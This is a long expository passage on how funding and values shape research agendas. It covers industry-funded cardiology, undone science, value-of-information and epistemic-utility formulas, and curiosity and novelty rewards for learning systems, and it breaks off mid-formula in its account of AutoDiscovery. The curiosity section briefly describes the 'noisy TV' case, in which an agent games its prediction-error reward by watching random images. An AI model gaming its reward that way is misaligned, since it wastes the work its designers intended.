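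Drug companies chose researchers like Morganroth and Winkle as academic partners. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs, where one speaker argued that measuring deaths was unreasonably expensive. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers whose methods still suited the companies published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. By the mid-1980s, even cardiologists without industry money were judging the drugs by their effect on heartbeats.

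In 1989, a large randomized trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Holman and Bruner do not think the companies had to corrupt anyone for this to happen. Morganroth had favored the same methods before he worked with industry, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

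### A model in which nobody is corrupted

A sceptic could say that the money must have influenced the cardiologists without their noticing. Holman and Bruner therefore built a computer model in which it cannot. They adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which scientists learn from their own results and from those of their colleagues. Twenty simulated scientists choose between giving patients a drug, which succeeds 45 percent of the time on average, and withholding it, which succeeds 50 percent of the time. The model works like this:

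1. **Scientists experiment.** In each round, every scientist runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.
2. **Their methods differ.** One scientist might count a regular heartbeat as a success, and another only survival. Each therefore has her own success rates, scattered around the averages, and for some of them the drug comes out ahead.
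3. **A company funds some of them.** It supports anyone whose methods give the drug a success rate well above its average, for example above 48 percent. The money pays for extra trials.
4. **Scientists leave and newcomers replace them.** A newcomer copies the methods of an existing scientist, and is more likely to copy one who runs more trials.

Suppose a newcomer joins nineteen scientists who each run 75 trials. Each scientist has about a 5 percent chance of passing her methods on to the newcomer. If a company pays one of them to run 100 more trials, that scientist's chance rises to about 11 percent. Her extra results also influence her colleagues' beliefs straight away. No scientist in the model changes her methods or conclusions because of who paid her.

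The scientists became less likely to settle on the better option as their methods became more varied, even without a company involved. Industry funding lowered that likelihood further, and larger grants lowered it more than smaller ones. When everyone used the same methods, the funding had no such effect, because the company could not choose scientists by their methods.

Holman and Bruner then added a public funder. In one version, it supported every scientist who ran at least 75 trials per round, which made the community less reliable. A scientist who could run only 60 trials by herself might reach 80 with industry money and so qualify for public money too. The community did much better when the public funder ignored the trials that industry had paid for.

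The simulated scientists never notice that their methods disagree, whereas real cardiologists argued about methods and eventually ran a trial that counted deaths. The model is therefore better at explaining how a mistake could spread than how long it would last. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, simulated a less simplified community and still found industry influence to be a plausible threat. In some of those simulations, industry steered scientists toward experiments from which they could expect to learn little.

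Holman and Bruner also assume that the company's drug is worse than no drug. If it were better, the same funding would presumably help scientists find this out sooner. This may partly explain why philosophers and specialists in research policy disagree so sharply about industry money. *What, Me Worry?* reports that research on policy has generally found partnerships between industry and universities beneficial, while almost all philosophers think they damage science. It suggests that each field has only a partial view.

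### Who decides that research is undone?

To call research "undone" seems to imply that someone ought to have done it, so the term looks like a value judgment presented as a description. Almost everything is unstudied, including the number of pebbles on most beaches, but nobody calls a missing pebble count undone science.

Frickel and colleagues can reply that the judgment belongs to the groups they study. A sociologist who reports that residents of Norco wanted research on short bursts of pollution, and that nobody had done it, is stating two facts. She does not have to agree with the residents, just as Weber's historian does not have to admire capitalism to see that it matters to people.

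People can disagree about whether research has been left undone. Some breast cancer campaigners want more research on pollution as a cause of the disease, but most of the women Sahra Gibbon interviewed at a leading British cancer charity had little interest in changing the research agenda. Research on pollution is therefore undone from the first group's point of view, even if other campaigners would rather spend the money on genetics.

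Campaigners can also cause gaps in research. Joanna Kempner and her colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they avoided. Some would not experiment on primates for fear of animal rights activists. Alcoholism researchers wanted to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink moderately, but regarded such trials as politically taboo because Alcoholics Anonymous had persuaded so many people that only lifelong abstinence works. Alcoholics who want to know whether they could learn to drink moderately have as much reason to complain about missing research as the residents of Norco do.

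But Frickel and colleagues do not always stick to this reply. They also say that important undone science may remain "implicit and unarticulated" until someone challenges the dominant approach. If no group has yet asked for the research, a sociologist who says it is missing must be making her own judgment, not just reporting what others want. She may be right, since people often cannot ask about a danger they have never heard of.

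The definition of undone science also covers only research that social movements and civil society want. It therefore excludes the topics favored by tobacco companies, which called for more research as insistently as any campaigner did. Most people would not call those topics undone science, and excluding them reflects a view about who deserves to be heard. That view may be a good one, but a sociologist who adopts it should defend it openly.

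A demand for more research can work against the people who make it. In the 1990s, environmentalists around the Great Lakes argued that regulators could never test all the chlorinated chemicals that industry produces, which number at least in the tens of thousands. They wanted regulators to presume that the whole class was dangerous. In their view, anyone who asked for more studies of individual chemicals was helping to preserve a system that could not work.

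### What the value-free ideal leaves alone

Suppose a scientist is reviewing everything published on the causes of lung disease, and most of it concerns air pollution because cigarette companies paid for that research. She gives each study the weight it deserves and ignores her own opinions about smoking. She has followed the value-free ideal, but what she can conclude still depends partly on what the companies wanted studied.

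A defender of the ideal can say that it is a rule for judging the evidence that exists, not a guarantee that the evidence is complete, and that a careful reviewer will add that there is little research on cigarettes. This is a fair answer when the reviewer can see that research is missing. Lacey makes a similar point about farming when he warns against treating a lack of evidence for an alternative as evidence that it would fail.

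The anti-arrhythmic drugs also show that ordinary scientific caution can prevent serious mistakes. Cardiologists had good evidence that the drugs made heartbeats more regular but much weaker evidence that they saved lives, a difference Lown saw at the start. Doctors who prescribed the drugs widely may not have used any improper values, but they treated evidence for the first claim as though it established the second. They could have avoided that mistake without knowing who had paid for the studies.

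Caution helps less with the democratic argument for the ideal, which is that experts should not replace the public's values with their own. A company can have much the same effect by deciding what experts have evidence about, even if scientists follow the ideal perfectly. Someone who supports the ideal for democratic reasons therefore has a reason to care how funders choose questions, even though the ideal lets them choose as they like.

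O'Connor and Freeborn suggest that a public body could collect industry's money and distribute it in the public interest. This would stop companies from choosing which researchers to fund, but the body would have to decide how much research on exercise is enough, and how much a study of sugary drinks matters by comparison. They also mention lotteries, which would spare the body from choosing among applicants. Somebody would still have to decide who could enter, and the rules might exclude residents who collect samples with a bucket and have no laboratory.

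## Value of information and epistemic utility

Economists, statisticians and philosophers have devised formulas to quantify the value of a study, and a public funder might use one to allocate research money. If the funder could rank questions with such a formula without first deciding what matters, it could choose research without relying on social or moral values.

### Peirce's economy of research

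The American philosopher Charles Peirce proposed a formula of this kind in 1879. In *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research*, which the journal *Operations Research* reprinted in 1967, he asks how to divide a fixed budget among several investigations. He calculates what he calls the economic urgency of each one, which is the benefit of making its answer slightly more accurate divided by the cost of doing so. The funder should spend on the most urgent problem until its urgency falls to that of the next, then fund both together. Economists now call this equalizing marginal utility. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) notes that Peirce used the idea less than ten years after economists introduced it. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, thinks the Note has a claim to be the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

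Research becomes less urgent as it proceeds because further accuracy takes more work and is less useful. Scientists usually need about four times as many observations to halve an error, and halving a smaller error prevents less harm. Peirce cites the chemist William Wollaston, who used a few test tubes on a tea tray to make great discoveries that a thousand well-equipped chemists of Peirce's own time could not match.

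In the simplest case, where no other uncertainty affects the decision, Peirce's assumptions make urgency equal to:

(h ÷ k) × r³

Here r is the size of the remaining error, k is how expensive the research is, and h is how much it matters to reduce the error. Suppose malaria and baldness research cost the same and start with the same error, but a funder gives malaria an h eight times as large. Malaria is then eight times as urgent, so it gets all the money at first. Once researchers have halved the error about malaria, its urgency falls to an eighth of what it was. The two problems are then equally urgent, and the funder should start paying for both. If she had given them the same h, she would have funded both from the start.

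Peirce gets h from practical life. People who are unsure of something take precautions they would not need if they knew more, and h depends on what those precautions cost. An engineer who does not know how strong a beam is spends money on more steel than necessary. But the main harm of not knowing how to treat malaria is that children die, and a funder cannot use Peirce's mathematics to compare a child's death with the cost of steel.

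Peirce comes closer to a purely scientific measure in *§23. Economy of Research*. He says that for the purposes of science the value of knowledge is "in one sense absolute", but that knowledge that leads to other knowledge is worth more in proportion to the trouble it saves. This gives the parasitologist a reason to develop a cheap blood test before she studies a thousand children. It doesn't give her a reason to study those children, because Peirce assumes we already have "a number of studies in which we are interested".

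The philosopher Nicholas Rescher revived Peirce's theory in the 1970s. Mapping Ignorance describes his proposed law that the number of important findings is only the square root of the number of routine ones. Under this law, 10,000 routine findings would bring 100 important ones, and scientists would need 40,000 to get 200. The law might help a government plan its budget, but someone has to decide which findings to count as important.

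### What an answer is worth before a decision

Decision theorists now usually ask how much better a decision would be if the person making it knew more. They use expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The expected value of perfect information is:

(expected utility of deciding after learning the truth) − (best expected utility available now)

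Suppose a health service is considering two new malaria treatments, A for adults and B for young children. It can adopt either, both or neither. The value of each is measured in thousands of years of healthy life gained or lost compared with the present treatment. A is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6, and B is equally likely to be worth +4 or −4.

If the health service had to decide today, it would adopt A, because adopting A has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −6) = 2. If it could learn the truth first, it would adopt A only if A were beneficial and otherwise change nothing, so its expected utility would be (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5. Learning the truth about A is therefore worth 5 − 2 = 3.

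Adopting B today has an expected utility of 0, the same as keeping the present treatment. Learning the truth first would raise this to (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 0) = 2, so the information is worth 2. A funder who can pay for only one study should choose A.

Now suppose she decides that a year of a young child's life should count twice as much as a year of an adult's. B's possible values become +8 and −8, and learning the truth about it is worth 4. B now leads by 4 to 3, although the treatments, patients and probabilities have not changed. Equal weights would also rest on a moral judgment, namely that a year counts the same at every age.

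B's figures would also double, to the same +8 and −8, if the funder discovered that twice as many children had malaria as she had thought. Someone who saw only those two numbers could not tell whether she had changed her mind about the facts or about what children's lives are worth.

Real studies are imperfect, so she should replace "learning the truth" with "learning the result". Suppose a trial gives the correct result 80 percent of the time, whether the treatment is beneficial or harmful. After a favorable result, A has an expected utility of (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −6) = 6.8, so the health service adopts it. After an unfavorable result, A's expected utility is −2.8, so the health service does not adopt it. The two results are equally likely, so the expected utility of deciding after the trial is 3.4, and the trial is worth 3.4 − 2 = 1.4.

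| | Treatment A | Treatment B | B with double weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best expected utility now | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of perfect information | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Value of a trial that is right 80 percent of the time | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Value of a trial that is right 60 percent of the time | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The weakest trial of A is worth nothing because it could not change the decision. Even after an unfavorable result, A would have an expected utility of 0.4, so the health service would still adopt it. An equally weak trial of B is worth something because the health service has no preference about B yet, and the trial's evidence would give it one.

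The funder must also subtract the cost of each study. If the better trial would cost the equivalent of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, the net value is 0.8 for A and 1.0 for B, so B is the better choice even with equal weights. But to express money in years of healthy life, she has to ask how else the money could be used and who would benefit.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published a famous argument about the value of free evidence in 1967. As Graves (1989) states the result in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, the expected utility of free information is never negative for someone who updates her beliefs by conditionalization, which means following Bayes' rule when she learns something for certain. L. J. Savage had shown the same thing in 1954, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note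 by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

The proof relies on the fact that, whatever a person learns, she can still do what she would have done without learning it. She will do something else only if, given the evidence, she expects it to turn out better. Looking at the evidence first therefore cannot lower her expected utility, and will raise it if there is any chance that the evidence will lead her to a better choice.

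Good's theorem applies only when the evidence is free and collecting it does not affect whether the agent's actions succeed. A genetic test could leave a patient worse off, for example, if she had to report the result to an insurer. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, thinks the conclusion is clearly false as a general claim and looks for the mistake in the theorem's presuppositions. People who give extra weight to bad outcomes may also have reason to refuse free information.

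Even where the theorem holds, it does not establish which evidence to seek first. It only compares carrying out a study with not carrying it out. The studies of A and B both pass this test because their values, 3 and 2, are above 0. Counting the pebbles on a beach also passes, since it would not lower anyone's expected utility if it were free. A funder with one grant needs the utilities to work out which study is worth more.

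She can make one kind of comparison without them. If one free study would answer everything that another would and more, she can choose the first. For example, a study that counts exactly how many children die of malaria in a region also shows whether the number is above a thousand. But a malaria trial doesn't answer any of the questions in a baldness trial.

The value of information also depends on having a decision to make. Someone who only wants to understand how stars form may have no decision that the answer could improve, so by this measure the research is worth nothing to her. A defender of pure research could reasonably conclude that this is the wrong measure and look for one that values knowledge apart from its uses.

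### Measuring information in bits

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposes a measure of the information gained from experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". He took it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, and it is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a question is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign changed. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it.

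Information is measured in bits. A yes-or-no question at even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, so an experiment that settles it provides 1 bit. An experiment that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time provides about 0.28 bits, because the scientist will still be somewhat unsure afterwards. One that is right 60 percent of the time provides only about 0.03 bits.

These figures are useful to someone who has already chosen a question. The parasitologist wants to know whether an inherited trait or antibodies protect the children, and considers the two explanations equally likely. If one test is right 80 percent of the time and another 60 percent, she can expect to learn nearly ten times as much from the first, and she can work this out without considering what anyone will do with the answer.

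The measure works much less well for comparing different questions. Suppose a jar contains an unknown number of grains of sand, with 1,024 equally likely possibilities. Finding out the number provides 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. Finding out whether a vaccine is safe, at even odds, provides 1 bit. By this measure, counting the sand is ten times as valuable as finding out whether the vaccine is safe.

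The difference comes from how finely each question divides the possibilities. Asking whether the number of grains is odd or even yields 1 bit, the same as the vaccine question. If researchers ask how often the vaccine causes serious side effects, and distinguish 1,024 equally likely rates, the answer yields 10 bits. The ranking therefore depends on how many possible answers someone chooses to distinguish, even though the jar and the vaccine stay the same.

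The level of detail that seems natural for a subject depends on what the investigator cares about. Doctors divide the possible rates of a vaccine's side effects into those that would make them withdraw it and those that would not, because they care about patients. A chemist studying impurities in the vaccine would divide the possibilities differently.

Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, finds that statisticians do not universally agree on what counts as a valid measure of an experiment's information.

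### Measuring accuracy

Philosophers who measure the quality of beliefs now mostly use accuracy rather than information. They describe a person as having a credence, or degree of confidence between 0 and 1, in each claim. Her credences are more accurate the higher they are in true claims and the lower they are in false ones. Many of these philosophers treat accuracy as the basic kind of epistemic utility, meaning the value of a state of belief simply as belief.

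The most popular measure is the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A lower score is better. Someone who is 0.8 confident that a vaccine is safe gets a penalty of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it is safe and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it isn't.

The Brier score is proper, meaning that anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects a lower penalty from her own credences than from any others. Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, shows how a score without this property can reward worse credences. A ball will be drawn at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. If the score adds up the absolute differences between credences and truth values without squaring them, a person with a credence of one third in each color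 gets a penalty of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A person with a credence of zero in each color gets a penalty of only 1, although one of the three balls must be drawn.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), Wayne Myrvold and Alejandro Pérez Carballo adapted Good's argument by replacing practical utility with epistemic utility. On this approach, a scientist can choose the investigation that she expects to improve her accuracy most. If she is 0.5 confident that a malaria drug works and 0.9 confident that a baldness treatment does, she expects an inaccuracy penalty of 0.25 for the first claim and 0.09 for the second. Learning the truth would remove either penalty, so she expects to gain more accuracy from the malaria study.

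This ranking gives each claim the same importance. Levinstein points out that people usually think it is better to be accurate about fundamental physics than about whether someone wore wool socks on a particular day. The natural way to allow for this is to multiply each squared difference by a weight for the claim's importance. If the scientist gives the baldness claim three times the weight of the malaria claim, the baldness claim's expected penalty is 0.27, and the baldness study becomes the better choice.

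It would be convenient if the requirement of propriety ruled out some of these weights, but any positive weights will do. Suppose someone's credence in a claim is 0.7. If she keeps it, she expects a penalty of (0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21. If she changes it to 0.9, she expects (0.7 × 0.01) + (0.3 × 0.81) = 0.25. Multiplying the importance of the claim by 100 changes these penalties to 21 and 25, so she should still keep her credence at 0.7. More generally, if her credence is p and the weight is w, the expected penalty for adopting a credence of x is:

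w × [p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²]

This is smallest when x equals p, for any positive w. Because the weights do not affect which credence a person should have, she cannot use accuracy's rules for credences to determine what the weights should be. But which study she should run can depend on the weights.

Accuracy also doesn't determine which claims she should have opinions about. If the penalty for inaccuracy is added up across her opinions, she can reduce it by dropping opinions about claims she is uncertain of. If it is averaged, she can reduce it to zero by dropping every opinion except a certainty such as "either it will rain tomorrow or it won't". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jennifer Carr began investigating how to compare sets of opinions about different claims in 2015, and noticed a similarity to a problem in population ethics, where philosophers disagree about whether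 to add up people's welfare or average it.

The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two questions, even with equal weights. If the sand question has one claim for each possible number of grains, and the vaccine question has one claim for "safe" and one for "unsafe", the expected Brier penalty is almost 1 for the sand and 0.5 for the vaccine. If counting the sand costs five times as much as studying the vaccine, a funder who wants the most bits per dollar will fund the sand count, while one who wants the greatest improvement in her Brier score per dollar will fund the vaccine study.

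### Hempel's and Levi's epistemic utilities

Before philosophers used accuracy scores, they tried assigning utilities to accepting or believing a claim, as Hempel did in 1962. In the simplest version, believing a true claim is worth +1, believing a false one is worth −1, and having no belief is worth 0. A person who wants to maximize her expected epistemic utility should then believe a claim if its probability is above one half.

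Someone more afraid of error can set the penalty for a false belief at 2 and keep the reward for a true one at 1, which raises the threshold to two thirds. William James argued that people must balance believing truths against avoiding errors, and Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”*, asks whether there is more than one rational way to do it.

However that question is answered, the balance does not determine which subjects are important. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy scores beliefs about fundamental physics at +10 if true and −20 if false, and beliefs about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park at +1 and −2. The threshold for belief is two thirds in both cases, because the penalty for a false belief is twice the reward for a true one. As with the Brier score, the tenfold difference in importance does not affect what a person should believe.

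*Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning* (2019) gives Isaac Levi's work of 1963 and 1967 as early examples of epistemic utility. Levi also rewarded answers for being informative. In one form of his theory, a scientist scores each answer by a weighted average of its probability and its content. An answer's content can be measured by the share of possible answers it rules out.

The parasitologist's three explanations illustrate this. After considering a milder strain of the parasite, she gave it a probability of 0.67, the inherited trait 0.22 and antibodies 0.11. "It is the milder strain" rules out two of the three explanations, so its content is also 0.67. "It is the milder strain or the inherited trait" has a probability of 0.89 but a content of only 0.33. If she gives probability and content equal weight, the first answer scores 0.67 and the second 0.61, so she should accept the first. If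 she gives probability a weight of 0.7, the second scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.67.

Levi's formula therefore accounts for scientists' desire for informative truths, which Hempel's simple formula leaves out. But it ranks answers to a question the scientist is already asking. It also depends on her list of possible answers, because dividing the milder strain into several strains would change the content of each answer.

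### Where the weights could come from

A funder could try to avoid choosing weights by giving every claim the same weight, but each subject's total weight would then depend on how many claims she uses to describe it. If she used four claims for baldness and two for malaria, baldness would get twice the total weight. To make equal weights fair, she would need a correct way to divide the world into claims, and the usual ways of counting truths have the same problem.

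She could instead derive the weights from decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levinstein has built on work by Mark Schervish to measure credences by how well a person would do by acting on them. A claim then gets more weight if more depends on it in practice. But these weights come from practical utilities, such as the value of a child's life, which the accuracy score was supposed to do without.

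The most ambitious attempt is to base the importance of claims on facts about the world. Levinstein gives the example of the speed of light, which deserves a large weight if it plays a central part in the fundamental laws of nature and much less if it plays none. If facts like this could fix the weights of all claims, a scientist might discover which questions were important the way she discovers anything else.

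Levinstein proves that this conflicts with the assumptions most accuracy theorists make. If the weight of one claim depends on whether another is true, a score that adds up separate penalties in the usual way cannot be proper in general. His example is Lyndon Johnson, whose early life would deserve far less attention if he had lost his second race for the US Senate and never become president.

Suppose a researcher does not know whether Johnson became president. She is 0.5 confident that he was unusually ambitious as a boy, and thinks there is an 80 percent chance he became president if he was and a 20 percent chance if he wasn't. The claim about his ambition has a weight of 3 if he became president and 1 if he did not. Her expected penalty is 0.5 if she keeps her credence at 0.5, but falls to about 0.46 if she raises it to 0.65. The score therefore gives her a reason to be more confident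 than her evidence warrants, because being right about his ambition counts for more if he became president, and in that case he was probably ambitious.

She can avoid this problem by fixing the weights before she starts, perhaps by estimating how important each claim is likely to be. The score is then proper again. But to estimate a claim's likely importance, she needs to know how much it would matter if Johnson became president, and she can't learn that from the theorem. Levinstein also considers giving up the assumption that the penalties add up, but doubts that this would work.

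His argument does not show that importance is a moral or social matter. He mentions medieval heresies and quasars, which most of the people who study them do not expect to bring any practical benefit, and a music fan who wants to know everything about the most talented singers. Curiosity like theirs could determine the weights, but someone who relies on it still has to put the weights into the formula herself.

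Numbers may also be unable to represent epistemic value at all. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler argue that philosophers who use such numbers must first prove that people's comparisons between states of belief have the right structure. For example, a scientist may be unable to say whether an accurate picture of malaria is better than an accurate picture of the early universe, even after the picture of malaria improves slightly. If each picture had a number, and her initial hesitation meant that the numbers were equal, the slight improvement should have made her prefer the picture of malaria.

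### What a funder can learn from the calculation

In *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, Nyrup (2017) uses decision theory to model which hypotheses deserve further work. He judges them by what scientists can expect to learn from pursuing them and whether doing so is a good use of limited resources. Duerr and Fischer also weigh expected gains against costs. They note that comparing two projects is easy when both cost the same or promise the same gain, but most pairs differ in both.

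A rough calculation can still expose inconsistency. Suppose the funder pays for the study of treatment A, worth 3 to adults, instead of the equally expensive study of treatment B, worth 2 to children before she gives them any extra weight. She has acted as if a year of a child's life counts for less than one and a half times a year of an adult's. The next year, she chooses a study worth 2 to children over an equally expensive one worth 4 to adults, which makes sense only if a child's year counts for at least twice an adult's. She may have changed her mind or had a reason she left out of the calculation, but she cannot defend both decisions with the same weight for children's years.

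Two members of a funding board can also find out whether they need to settle a moral disagreement. If one thinks that years of life count equally at all ages and the other gives children's years 1.4 times as much weight, both should choose the study of A. They need to agree on the weight only if someone proposes one above 1.5, or if new evidence narrows the difference in value between the two studies.

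This works only if the board writes down its weights separately from its estimates of the facts. Otherwise, a member who favors the study of B could raise her estimate of how many children it would help, and nobody would see that she was expressing a moral view. If the weights are recorded separately, patients and taxpayers can object to them without disputing the medical evidence.

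## Curiosity, novelty and interestingness as machine objectives

A funder who calculates the value of information has to supply her own weights for what matters. Engineers can build learning systems without such weights by giving them an intrinsic reward, which a system earns for novelty, surprise or learning rather than for completing an assigned task. Such a system could choose research questions without anyone telling it to prefer research on malaria to research on baldness. Whether its choices would be free of social and moral values depends on how the designer defines the reward and what she gives the system to learn from.

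### Prediction error and the noisy television

The simplest of these rewards pays a system for meeting things it cannot predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested it in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari video games. At each moment the agent takes an action, predicts what it will see next, and earns a reward equal to the size of its mistake:

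‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is what the agent sees now, a is its action, and x′ is what it sees next. The function φ turns a picture into a list of features, and f is the agent's prediction of those features. The agent's reward is high in places it has rarely visited and falls as it learns to predict them.

Burda and colleagues gave their agents neither the score nor a signal that a game had ended, but agents with one choice of features scored more points than randomly acting agents in 75 percent of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The pattern of bricks becomes more complicated as the player hits more of them, so a curious agent kept hitting them. It also avoided losing, because that brought back the familiar complete wall.

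Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity worked in games because game designers are good at leading players from one challenge to the next. In some games, a curious agent did worse than a random one. The natural world is not designed to lead a curious agent to the causes of malaria, so these results are weak evidence that pursuing prediction error would lead a machine to important scientific questions.

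In the best-known failure of this reward, an agent finds a television that shows random images. The agent can never learn to predict the next image, so its reward never falls and it may watch forever. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes this as a way of gaming the reward, since watching adds nothing to the value of the agent's information. A research system with the same reward might spend its whole budget trying to predict exactly when single radioactive atoms will decay.

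Engineers tried to solve the problem by using only features of things the agent can affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that researchers defeated this solution by giving the agent a remote control that let it change the random picture.

The designer has to judge what is important when choosing φ. Burda and colleagues want features that leave out irrelevant details but contain "all the important information", and the formula does not specify which information is important. If they keep every pixel, small irrelevant details may dominate the errors. If they keep only what the agent can control, they may lose important things it cannot immediately affect. Someone building φ for microscope images of blood would probably keep the number of malaria parasites and discard the exact shade of the dye, while a chemist who makes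 dyes might do the opposite.

### Learning progress and compression progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had proposed early versions of the prediction-error reward, soon changed it to pay for improvement. Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer later developed the same idea. The reward for learning progress is the learner's earlier error minus its current error. Suppose a robot can watch any of three things for an hour:

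| What the robot watches | Error at first | Error after an hour | Reward for error after an hour | Reward for progress over the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dark wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random dots | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A swinging pendulum | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

A robot rewarded for prediction error will end up watching random dots, because it can never learn to predict them. A robot rewarded for improving its predictions will instead watch a pendulum until it has nothing more to learn from it.

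*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares several rewards in a grid of 900 cells, half of which show a new random pattern of 200 pixels at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the system using one of Schmidhuber's early rules had an average error of 7.1 on the predictable cells, about what it would get by guessing one half for every pixel. With another of his rules, the error was 2.9. This would be expected if the first rule rewarded error and the second rewarded improvement.

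Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives a more general version. A system stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Whenever it finds one, it earns a reward in proportion to the number of bits saved. Newton's law of gravity would earn a large reward, because one short formula replaces a great many separate records of falling objects. Schmidhuber defines how interesting some data D are to an observer O as:

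I(D, O) ∝ ∂B(D, O) ÷ ∂t

B rises as the observer needs fewer bits to describe the data, so data are interesting while the observer is finding shorter descriptions of them. Darkness is boring because the observer already has its shortest description, and random dots are boring because they have no description shorter than the dots themselves.

This formula makes interest depend on the observer. A program that can fit only straight lines will make no progress on the seasonal rise and fall of malaria cases, so the case counts will be as boring as random dots under the formula. They will also count as boring for a program that has already learned the seasonal pattern. Schmidhuber specifies the objective but leaves the choice of learner to the designer, who therefore partly decides which subjects the program will study.

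The designer also decides what the computer records. Suppose 500 patients receive a new malaria drug and 500 receive the old one, and 5 percent of the first group die compared with 10 percent of the second. A computer that uses this difference to shorten its record of who died will save only about 7 bits. If it detects that the right half of a million-pixel black-and-white image is a copy of the left half, it could save as many as 500,000 bits. By this measure, the duplicated image is more than 70,000 times as interesting as a drug that halves deaths. The designer could record fewer pixels or count each bit about deaths many times over, but she would do so because she thinks deaths matter more than pixels.

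Another difficulty is that Schmidhuber's agent favors subjects it can learn quickly and with little effort, because it turns away from things that would take more effort to compress than others. Laudan's standard for pursuit had the same weakness, as the case of general relativity showed.

Schmidhuber defends curiosity partly for its usefulness, arguing that an agent with a better explanation of the past will be better at reaching whatever goals it has. He deliberately ignores the possibility that curiosity could do harm. An agent rewarded for curiosity in this way would be as willing to study how to spread malaria as how to stop it.

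### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed rewarding a system for doing something different from what it has done before. Their method, novelty search, suits problems in which heading straight for a goal leads to a dead end. A robot that always moves toward the exit of a maze may get stuck behind a wall, whereas one that looks for new places will eventually go around it. The novelty of a behavior x is its average distance from the k most similar past behaviors, n₁ to n_k:

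(1 ÷ k) × [d(x, n₁) + … + d(x, n_k)]

To use the formula, a designer has to choose which features describe a behavior and how to measure the distance d between two behaviors. Suppose a research system has run ten trials of malaria drugs and can now run either a laboratory study of the malaria parasite or a trial of a baldness treatment. If the designer describes studies only by disease, with distance 0 for the same disease and 1 for a different one, the baldness trial scores 1 and the parasite study 0. If she describes them only by method, the scores are reversed. She could include both features, but then she would have to decide how to weight them.

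A system can also easily find novelty where nobody would want to look. It could count the pebbles on one beach after another, and each would be new if location were one of the features. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that looking for diverse hypotheses is not enough in automated science, because there are so many possible hypotheses and some regions of the hypothesis space are much less likely than others to lead to discoveries.

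### Asking a language model what is interesting

In 2023, Lehman and Stanley, with Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, described a system called OMNI. It adds a language model's judgment of which tasks are interesting to a measure of learning progress, so that an agent doesn't keep practicing trivial variations. The designer no longer has to define "interesting" because the model has learned from human writing what people tend to find interesting.

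This makes the source of the values easy to identify. A model that learned from archaeology books written when stone weapons seemed more interesting than household tools would probably rate questions about weapons more highly. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that further training on people's preferences among answers pushes models toward familiar ideas. They asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that the answers converged. A funder who consulted several models might therefore get much the same answer from all of them.

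### Bayesian surprise and AutoDiscovery

Agarwal and colleagues object that interestingness is too vague to guide a search, since even human scientists often disagree about it. Their system, AutoDiscovery, starts from a dataset, with no research question, and looks for results that change a language model's mind. It works as follows:

1. **Propose.** The language model suggests a hypothesis that the data could test.
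2. **Ask.** The system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the positive answers.
3. **Test.** The model writes and runs a program to test the hypothesis on the data.
4. **Ask again.** The system shows the model the result and asks 30 more times.
5. **Compare.** It calculates how far the model's belief has moved, and uses this to choose which hypotheses to develop further.

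If the model answers "true" k times out of n before the test and k′ times after it, AutoDiscovery represents its beliefs by two probability distributions:

before: Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

after: Beta(1 + k + k′, 1 + 2n − k − k′)

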